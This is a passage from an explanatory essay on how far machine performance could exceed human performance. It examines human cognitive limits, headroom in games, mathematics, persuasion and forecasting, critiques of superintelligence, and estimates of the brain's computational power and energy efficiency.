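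Other critics think the output figure leaves out too much. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, similarly argues that choosing which face of a Rubik's cube to turn takes little information, but turning it requires grip, balance and constant correction by touch, none of which counts towards the 10 bits. Jiang also notes that the measurements do not rule out a faster stream of internal plans that never reaches behaviour.

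Zheng and Meister doubt that any such stream exists. They argue that the feeling of seeing a whole scene in rich detail is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. For unconscious learning, they cite kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a narrower range of angles, a change of only about two bits. This one slow example doesn't rule out faster unconscious learning, which they accept is conceptually possible.

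If the estimate is right, it is a limit on how fast people make choices, but we can infer very little from it about how good those choices are. A choice among 32 legal chess moves is worth at most five bits, whether a beginner or the world champion makes it. So Zheng and Meister need a further premise about how speed improves performance to support their prediction that machines will excel at every human task because computing power keeps doubling.

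Their observation that people think about one thing at a time matters more for the quality of reasoning. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, whereas a computer can examine many at once. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why humans cannot run a thousand thoughts in parallel. Serial thinking and a working memory of about four items together limit how many options a person can compare before time runs out.

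### Where people come close to the optimum

Perception provides the best evidence on the other side. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, that they could see, touch or both. Sight and touch each give a slightly unreliable estimate. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, the best combined estimate is a weighted average:

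estimate = wᵥ × (height by sight) + wₜ × (height by touch)

wᵥ = (1/σᵥ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²) and wₜ = 1 − wᵥ

Here σᵥ² and σₜ² are the variances of sight and touch, which measure how widely repeated estimates scatter. The less a sense scatters, the more weight it gets. If touch has four times the variance of sight, for example, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The variance of the combined estimate is:

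σ² = σᵥ²σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

This is always lower than the variance of either sense alone.

The researchers first measured each sense separately. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch. They could detect a 4% difference by sight when the image was clear, but the difference had to be 20% when the researchers had added a lot of visual noise. The formula uses those figures to give sight a weight of about 0.8 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest one.

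Ernst and Banks then let people look and touch together, and secretly made the two heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. The height people perceived showed how much weight they gave each sense. The weights shifted with the noise much as the formula predicts, and people's accuracy with both senses was close to the predicted best. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have reset the weights within the one second each ridge was presented.

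That is impressive, but the conflicts between the senses were small, and the researchers expected that people might disregard one sense if the conflicts were larger. The participants were also close to optimal only given the noise in human eyes and fingers. A cheap pair of callipers would measure the ridge far more accurately than any of them, and a machine with better sensors would have better data to work with.

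### Biases as the best use of limited resources

Could the same be true of reasoning? Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists model the mind as making the best use of limited time and computation. Classical theories of rationality tell a person to choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. These theories ignore the cost of working out which action that is. In simplified notation, a resource-rational mind instead uses the strategy

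h* = argmax over h ∈ H(B) of { E[u | h] − E[c | h] }

where H(B) is the set of mental strategies that a brain B can carry out. E[u | h] is the average value of the results that strategy h brings in the person's environment, and E[c | h] is the average cost of the time and mental effort it takes. "Argmax" means the strategy for which the difference is greatest.

In anchoring, for example, someone who has just heard one city's population and has to guess another's may start from the first number and adjust it step by step. Each step takes effort and improves the guess a little less than the one before. The person stops when another step isn't worth the effort, while the guess is still too close to the starting number. This creates a predictable bias, but the strategy may still be better overall than a slower one that removes it. The economist Herbert Simon made a similar case in the 1950s for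 taking the first option that is good enough.

A weakness of this approach is that nobody can directly observe the cost c of a thought, so a researcher who is free to choose c can make almost any mistake look sensible. The explanation is convincing only where someone has measured c separately, or where it correctly predicts how errors change when people get more time or higher rewards. Lieder and Griffiths offer it mainly as a method for building models and do not expect people's shortcuts to fit it perfectly. It has trouble explaining the doctors' tenfold error, since lives were at stake and a few hours' training in counting would have prevented it.

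### Best for a brain, or best without a brain's limits

Much of the dispute about human rationality disappears once we specify the resources available to the reasoner. A person may reason as well as anything could with a human brain's time, memory and senses, and still reason far worse than a system with more of them. If a larger system B′ can run every strategy that a smaller system B can, without using more resources to do so, then its best strategy is at least as good as B's, because it can always use B's. Its best strategy may be much better, or no better, as in noughts and crosses.

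Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A human lifetime is less than a million hours, each person has a single brain that cannot be enlarged, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Short lives make fast learning valuable, small brains have to break problems into manageable parts, and people who cannot copy memories need language, teaching and institutions to pass on what they know.

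Machines need not share any of the three limits, and the Rubik's cube shows what difference this can make. Researchers have used a large amount of computation to establish that no position needs more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50, though they are trying to save time rather than moves, so the comparison makes them look worse than they are. Human methods are far from optimal in the number of moves, but they need much less storage. According to Griffiths, a human method fits in a short booklet, whereas the shortest solutions fill a gigantic lookup table.

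Griffiths concludes that machines may have a different kind of intelligence. He thinks, for instance, that only a limited reasoner has to break a problem into subgoals, since one with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. This partly supports Neil Lawrence's view that the limited communication between human minds is also a source of their strengths. But if Griffiths is right, a machine that lacks such habits may not need them.

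Premise 1 concerns the best possible performance without a brain's limits, so evidence that people use their brains well does not count against it. That evidence does affect how a machine could outperform people. If brains waste much of their capacity, a machine with equal resources could beat them through better methods alone. It would need more resources or better data if brains use their capacity nearly perfectly, as they seem to when they combine sight and touch. Larger hardware is therefore more important if humans are near-optimal, although it might not help with a particular task.

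### Why natural selection leaves room for improvement

Some defenders of human ability argue that intelligence helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection would already have produced a smarter brain if one were possible. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of reasoning in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), a paper about drugs and other ways of enhancing people. They recommend asking why humans have not already evolved a supposed improvement, and they describe three kinds of good answer.

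One reason human reasoning falls short of the best possible is that the trade-offs that shaped the brain have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden for ancestors who often went hungry. The same amount of energy is trivial for a machine connected to a power station. The tasks people face have changed as well. Our ancestors never had to interpret a screening test, so natural selection is unlikely to have prepared people to do so.

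Bostrom and Sandberg also argue that selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, which may differ from what people value. Someone who proved great theorems but had no children would not pass on their genes. Overconfidence could spread if it attracted allies and mates, even though it makes beliefs less accurate.

Finally, evolution can't reach some designs, because selection works through small changes that each have to survive on their merits. A lineage can therefore get stuck with a poor layout. The human eye, unlike the octopus's, has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to leave through a hole. Humans may think one thing at a time for a similar reason. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first nervous systems steered small sea creatures towards food. An animal that can be in only one place needs to make only one such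 decision at a time, and human thought may have inherited that design. This is a hypothesis, and they leave open how the brain's wiring would impose the restriction.

Larger brains have drawbacks besides using more energy. Babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal, as Luke Muehlhauser pointed out, and children need many years of care while their brains mature. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Jiang reports that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main electrical rhythms kept much the same frequencies. A small number of thick, fast fibres may make up for the extra distance.

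Jiang also describes a more speculative idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, that the speed of muscles determines the speed of the brain. The proteins that make muscles contract are similar in all mammals, so an animal would gain little from sending its muscles commands much faster. If this is right, human thought is slow partly because the body could not have used faster thought. This limit would not apply to a machine that works on mathematics or software.

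The evolutionary argument still gives some reason to doubt that a simple change could make a brain much better without drawbacks. Natural selection has been refining nerve cells for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone who expects such a change should explain why it has not already evolved. But the argument concerns brains made of living cells, in bodies that had to find food and reproduce. It gives little reason to expect machines to have the same limit, although they also face some of the brain's problems, such as signal delays.

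### Variation among people with similar brains

People also differ greatly in ability, though their brains have the same basic design and use similar amounts of energy. The New York Times describes a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the average person typed 51 words a minute and a small fraction managed 120 or more. The range of human ability in chess is so wide that programs took decades to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest.

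Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. In *Meta-analysis of Associations between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Differences in wiring, upbringing and practice must matter far more, so large gains in performance do not always require a much larger brain.

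Some of the variation between people at a single task reflects specialisation, which complicates the comparison. A chess champion has practised for thousands of hours that other people spent on other things, and so may have used the same amount of time differently rather than better. Nobody has time to become a champion at everything, but a machine that could copy skills from one system to another would avoid that trade-off.

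Genetics suggests, as variation in ability alone cannot, that even the best person falls short of the limit. Thousands of genetic differences each slightly affect test scores, and almost certainly nobody has ever had the favourable version of all of them. If their effects simply added up, a person who did would far outscore anyone who has lived. The effects might not add up that far, because versions that have never all occurred together could interfere with one another or damage health. Even so, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cleverest person so far had reached the highest level that a human brain allows.

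## How far above humans performance can go

Even if the cleverest person so far falls short of the limit, the gap might be small. Human error doesn't show that the gap is large, because some errors are unavoidable given the available information. A forecaster who is wrong about rain three weeks ahead may still have reasoned well. How much premise 1 matters for a task depends on the size of this gap, which is the task's headroom.

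For most tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible performance. But once a machine beats the best humans, its lead is a minimum for how far above humans performance can go. If a later machine beats the first one, the minimum rises. Establishing a maximum requires other evidence, such as a proof that nothing could do better. A halt in progress is weaker evidence, because the people building the machines may be stuck.

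### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a difference between two players into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 0.91. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2,882, in 2014. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists rate the strongest versions of the program Stockfish at about 3,650. That 768-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.988, equivalent to winning 97 or 98 games out of 100 and drawing the rest. This figure is rough because people now rarely play serious games against programs, so the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

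Chess programs may have little room to improve beyond Stockfish. The top programs usually draw with one another from the normal starting position, so testers often start them from lopsided positions to get decisive games. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, draws also limit how high ratings can go. A program that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the other half would score 25%, which corresponds to a rating only about 190 Elo points below the perfect player's.

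The gap looks wider in Go. The website Go Ratings has rated the strongest professional, Shin Jin-seo, at around 3,850 in recent years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the program AlphaGo Zero on a roughly similar scale. Taken literally, the difference means Shin would win about one game in 2,000, but it may be exaggerated because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs.

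AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, then lost 89 of 100 games to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. So a program can have a perfect record against people and still play far below the best possible level. These figures describe ordinary games, however, and KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that they can miss serious weaknesses.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified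 it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Many other open problems were solved in the same period. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The count includes problems solved by AI alone and by people with heavy AI assistance.

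The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that unaided mathematicians were not working at the limit of what is possible, even though Claude had human help. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because of that guidance, the proof is only weak evidence that Claude could have found it alone.

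A release by OpenAI in October is better evidence about machines working alone. The company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them. It said a single AI agent had produced almost all of these from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They estimate that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs.

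The model fully solved about 6% of the problems posed, so it was probably well below the best possible performance. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also far from the best possible, at least in length. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version appeared within five days. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed the shorter version.

Critics have questioned what kind of ability these results show. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay from August, sorts AI's advances into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The later figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of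 AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The point about known techniques holds up better. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, includes one from Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems could not be further apart. If this is typical, much of the room to exceed human performance lies in breadth and persistence. A mathematician has time to master only some of the field's techniques and try them on some of its problems, whereas a model can try far more combinations. That would still exceed human performance, but it doesn't show that machines can invent whole theories that people could not.

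Solving a problem does not always reveal much room for improvement. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies, and the standard fast method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for a list of n numbers. One of OpenAI's results reduces the number of steps by raising log n to a power very slightly below 1. Even ignoring overhead, the saving on a list of a billion numbers would be less than one part in a billion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use the method soon, though he thinks people who understood the ideas behind such results would find practical uses for some of them.

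### Persuasion

Persuasion is a harder test of how far performance can exceed that of humans, because success depends on the listener as well as the speaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So some of the best human persuaders were well below what is possible, at least in the settings studied.

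Nobody knows how much further persuasion could improve. If a canvasser persuades one listener in ten to donate, no persuader can do more than ten times as well. The limit must be lower than that, because some people have no money to spare and others have good reasons to refuse. We therefore can't extrapolate from a threefold lead today to a thirtyfold lead later.

### Tasks with low ceilings

In solved games such as checkers, no player can improve on perfect play. Other tasks have low limits on performance because of missing information, chance or the amount of computation they require.

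In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose a simplified weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C that doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4°C. That happens after six doublings, or 12 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast would last about 32 days. A forecast for a full year would need instruments about 10⁵³ times as accurate. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster, so better instruments would extend the forecast by less. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the weather or choose better places to measure it, but could not deduce the digits that the instruments didn't measure.

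Chance sets a stricter limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives the example of radioactive decay, whose timing nobody can predict with certainty. If an atom has an even chance of decaying within the hour, even the best possible predictor will be right about whether it decays only half the time, the same as someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

Most questions about the future are uncertain partly because of chance and partly because of ignorance. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For events with a true probability p, no forecaster can expect to score below p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for events that are 90% likely.

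In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a test that compares the predictions of people and language models. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Even if models have now matched them, that would not show how much further forecasts could improve, because nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from chance, which no reasoning can remove, and how much from facts they missed.

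The amount of computation required limits performance on a third group of tasks. Suppose a courier wants to fill a van as exactly as possible and checks every combination of parcels. Each extra parcel doubles the number of combinations. If one computer can handle 40 parcels in the time available, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 60, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A better method can matter more than faster hardware. If a better method needed only 10% more computation for each extra parcel, the same million-fold speedup would add about 145 parcels.

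Walsh acknowledges that such limits often concern the worst case, and that practical shortcuts may do well. The courier would probably be happy with a van that was 99% as full as possible, and fast methods can guarantee that. But Walsh argues that for some problems, even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate answers.

Some questions have no general method of solution. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. Fox lists breaking the laws of physics and computing what no Turing machine can compute as the two things no machine could do, however intelligent.

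None of these limits rules out superintelligence, but they restrict what it could accomplish. Because of them, we can't safely infer from chess or mathematics that performance can far exceed the human level in every task.

### Are the limits far above us?

Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, although his paper is often cited against superintelligence. The paper disputes a "singularity" in which machines improve themselves exponentially and leave people far behind. One of his arguments also bears on premise 1. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, or that the limit must be far above it. He suggests that intelligence may be subject to limits that emerge in complex systems, such as the one that seems to keep human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

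This argument does not refute premise 1 but questions how much it matters. That was reasonable for many tasks in 2016. Later results have provided the reason Walsh found missing for Go and for solving open mathematical problems, but his doubt still applies to tasks such as negotiating a treaty or governing a country.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answers Walsh point by point. He accepts that physical and theoretical limits exist, but replies that they may be too far away to matter in practice. He adds that a superintelligence need not solve unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. The second reply works, but the first doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Walsh never denied that the limits might be distant. Resolving it would require measurements on a particular task.

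They also disagree about whether repeated improvements would add up to a large gain. Walsh points out that if each generation of machines gained half as much as the one before, intelligence would never more than double, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without limit. He is right that diminishing returns don't imply a limit, but his series takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10 and over 270 million to reach 20, so unlimited growth could still be too slow to notice.

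### Is intelligence a single scale?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a more radical objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit because no physical quantity is infinite, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

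The last question challenges premise 1, but Kelly's own squirrel example helps to answer it. If a squirrel can remember places better than we can with its small brain, human memory for places is not at the maximum. Walsh also argues that, after Copernicus and Darwin, we should not expect human intelligence to be at a special point on the spectrum, as the highest possible point would be. Superintelligence doesn't require an infinite scale, since a finite limit well above human performance would be enough.

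Kelly's argument that there are many kinds of thinking doesn't refute premise 1 either. Superintelligence as defined here is judged one task at a time, and a system can be better than people at each of a thousand tasks without anyone combining the results into one number. Kelly's argument does count against graphs that place mice, people and future machines on a single rising line, and against forecasts that "intelligence" will double every few years.

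Kelly has a stronger argument against premise 4, the claim that more speed and scale improve performance wherever there is room. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind should lose to specialists. He observes that machines as a class outdo people at every physical feat, yet no single machine beats an average person at all of them. This trade-off constrains any system with fixed resources, but it constrains software less, because one computer can store a chess program and a medical model and run whichever it needs. Doing so takes extra storage, and the computer will occasionally choose the wrong program. A large enough system might therefore come close to the best specialist in every field, though nobody has shown that this works for tasks that require many skills at once.

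Kelly's other point against premise 4 is that thinking is only one part of discovery. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn what subatomic particles do. He is right, and the same limit applies to any task whose answer depends on data nobody has collected.

### Could a machine be larger than a person?

On 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They concede that lamp posts exceed people "in narrow dimensions", but insist that general largeness is different. They call "human-level largeness" meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. They also claim that humans have "universal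 largeness", since anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair, and that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together.

The parody rebuts the argument that nothing could exceed human intelligence because there are many measures of intelligence. A container ship is larger than a person by any sensible measure, and we can see this without agreeing on a formula for largeness. The parody defends premise 1 against this kind of objection, but it provides no positive evidence for that premise or any other. We know ships are larger than people because we have seen them, but no one has seen a machine that outperforms people at every cognitive task.

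The comparison between size and thinking is also imperfect, because adding a person to a machine always makes the pair larger but doesn't always make it better at a task. Human advice to a strong chess program, for example, doesn't always improve its play. So the claim the parody targets, that humans and machines together will always beat machines alone, is even weaker for thinking than for size.

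### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against a single scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless possible goals and environments, any overall score depends on how each is weighted. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different number.

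Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that people lack intelligence. On this view, neither a ridiculous mistake nor a high IQ test score is enough to judge a system's general ability. KataGo fits the description well, since it is superhuman in ordinary games but vulnerable to the ring attack.

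From this they predict that a system with some superhuman abilities and some serious gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. As long as human brains and AI systems have different designs, people will probably keep some advantages. This challenges the word "every" in premise 4, and with it the step from many superhuman abilities to superintelligence. It is compatible with premise 1, since each task could still have plenty of room for performance above the human level.

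The argument is convincing as a description of today's systems, but it gives less support to the prediction. Different designs explain why machines overtake people in an unfamiliar order, but not why machines would never overtake people at the last few tasks. Suppose people score 100 on every task, while a machine scores between 60 and 1,000. Doubling all the machine's scores would leave it just as uneven, but it would then beat people at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would need to show that improvement at some tasks stalls below the human level. Defenders of the hardware route would need evidence that more computing power raises the lowest scores as well as the highest.

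## The brain's computing power and energy use

Writers who argue that hardware could let machines surpass people usually compare computers with the brain, asking how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does and how much energy each operation would take. The answers matter for premise 3, that the brain's physical limits do not apply to machines. A better-designed machine might outdo the brain on the same 20 watts if the brain wastes energy, but it would need more power if the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows.

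### How many operations would be enough

The most detailed estimate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. He tried four methods and summarized their results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

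The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the signals between neurons. He thinks a typical neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP per spike, and he allows up to 100 in case the model leaves something out, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range. He guesses that learning fits within this range too, and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little because most are slower or less precise.

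A second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations per second. That becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, number of neurons or something else. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does more. Scaling up from neural networks that more fully predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

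Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. A program that labels photographs uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten a second, roughly as fast as people can recognise them. If fully matching people at this task would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

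The third method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. An ideal computer that ran on 20 watts and erased one bit per FLOP could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more than that, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because a computer can in theory perform long calculations while erasing very few bits.

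Researchers have also estimated the brain's computing power by comparing how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used supercomputers for this comparison and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100 chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either figure.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹. These are one person's judgements, and he stresses how little anyone knows about how the brain processes information. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

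Other estimates vary even more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists one by the researcher Eric Drexler of less than 10¹⁵, and three by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are higher because they estimated what it would take to emulate a brain at various levels of detail, whereas Carlsmith only considered a computer that could do the same tasks.

### Why 10¹⁵ is not a minimum

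Carlsmith compares his project to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a more efficient design would need. The brain is likewise only one example of a system that does these tasks, and a program that worked differently might need far fewer operations. For example, a computer multiplies two numbers with a single FLOP, while a person doing it on paper uses a whole brain for minutes.

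To match a brain, a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would also need enough memory and fast enough data transfer to keep its processors busy, both of which Carlsmith assumes. It would also need the right software, and creating that software for current AI involves a training run that takes vastly more computation than a single use of the trained system.

A more basic objection is that synapses don't perform FLOPs at all. A reader raised it in a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a post that closed an online debate about the brain's energy use. A computer rated at a million FLOP/s can take a million pairs of numbers every second and return a million correct results, but no such test exists for "synaptic operations". The commenter estimates that a person given the same test would manage under 0.008 FLOP/s, because multiplying two long numbers by hand takes at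 least a couple of minutes.

The commenter does not think this undermines Carlsmith, who estimates what a computer would need to match the brain and never assumes that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. The mistake is to treat his estimate as a count of what the brain does, as people often do when they calculate its energy per operation. At 10¹⁵ per second, that calculation still has a physical meaning, because 10¹⁵ is also the top of Carlsmith's range for the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second. The result is then the energy the brain uses per arriving spike. If only 10¹³ spikes arrive each second, the brain uses a hundred times as much energy per spike.

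### The gap above the Landauer limit

Dividing 20 watts by 10¹⁵ operations per second gives:

20 J/s ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per operation

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 million

The brain uses nearly ten million times as much energy per operation as the minimum needed to erase one bit. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, put the ratio at about half a million, which implies roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain. He concluded that biology is "simply not that efficient", and that an AI could in principle use far less energy than a brain to do the same computation.

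His explanation was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane before it can send another fast spike. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient. All of metabolism depends on this enzyme, so natural selection has favored improvements to it for over 1.5 billion years, whereas large brains evolved much more recently.

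The physicist Jess Riedel also expects the brain to waste energy, because he thinks most of what goes on in it, such as maintaining cells, produces heat but has nothing to do with computation (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*). Even the nerves that carry the signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for such a simple message.

The comparison understates the brain's efficiency because one multiplication usually erases more than one bit. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal 20-watt computer could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 different values, but only about 10¹⁹ with today's multiplier circuits. By the second figure, the brain uses about 10,000 times the minimum energy, rather than 7 million times.

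The limit could arguably be lower. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) divides each layer of an artificial neural network into two steps. The first multiplies and adds, and a suitable machine could run it backwards without losing information. Only the second, which sets negative results to zero, is irreversible. Most of the arithmetic in such a network happens in the first step, so in theory most of it requires no minimum amount of energy. Nobody has yet built a practical computer that takes advantage of this.

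### Cannell's case that the brain is efficient

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware, accepts the Landauer limit but denies that a synapse's energy use should be compared with the energy needed to erase a single bit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) tries to work out the least energy a device could use to do a synapse's job, given the kinds of hardware people know how to build. He starts from the idea that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It does this by letting charged particles through a membrane, so the result is an amount of charge rather than a string of digits.

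Such an operation is noisy, because each particle sometimes crosses when it shouldn't or fails to cross when it should. If N particles take part, the random variation in the total grows roughly with the square root of N. The number of levels one can tell apart is then also about √N:

levels ≈ N ÷ √N = √N

An 8-bit value has 256 levels, so it needs about 256² = 65,536 particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. He gives each particle about 0.1 electronvolts, close to the voltage at which neurons work. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) One operation then costs at least:

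65,536 × 0.1 eV ≈ 6,500 eV ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ J

For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

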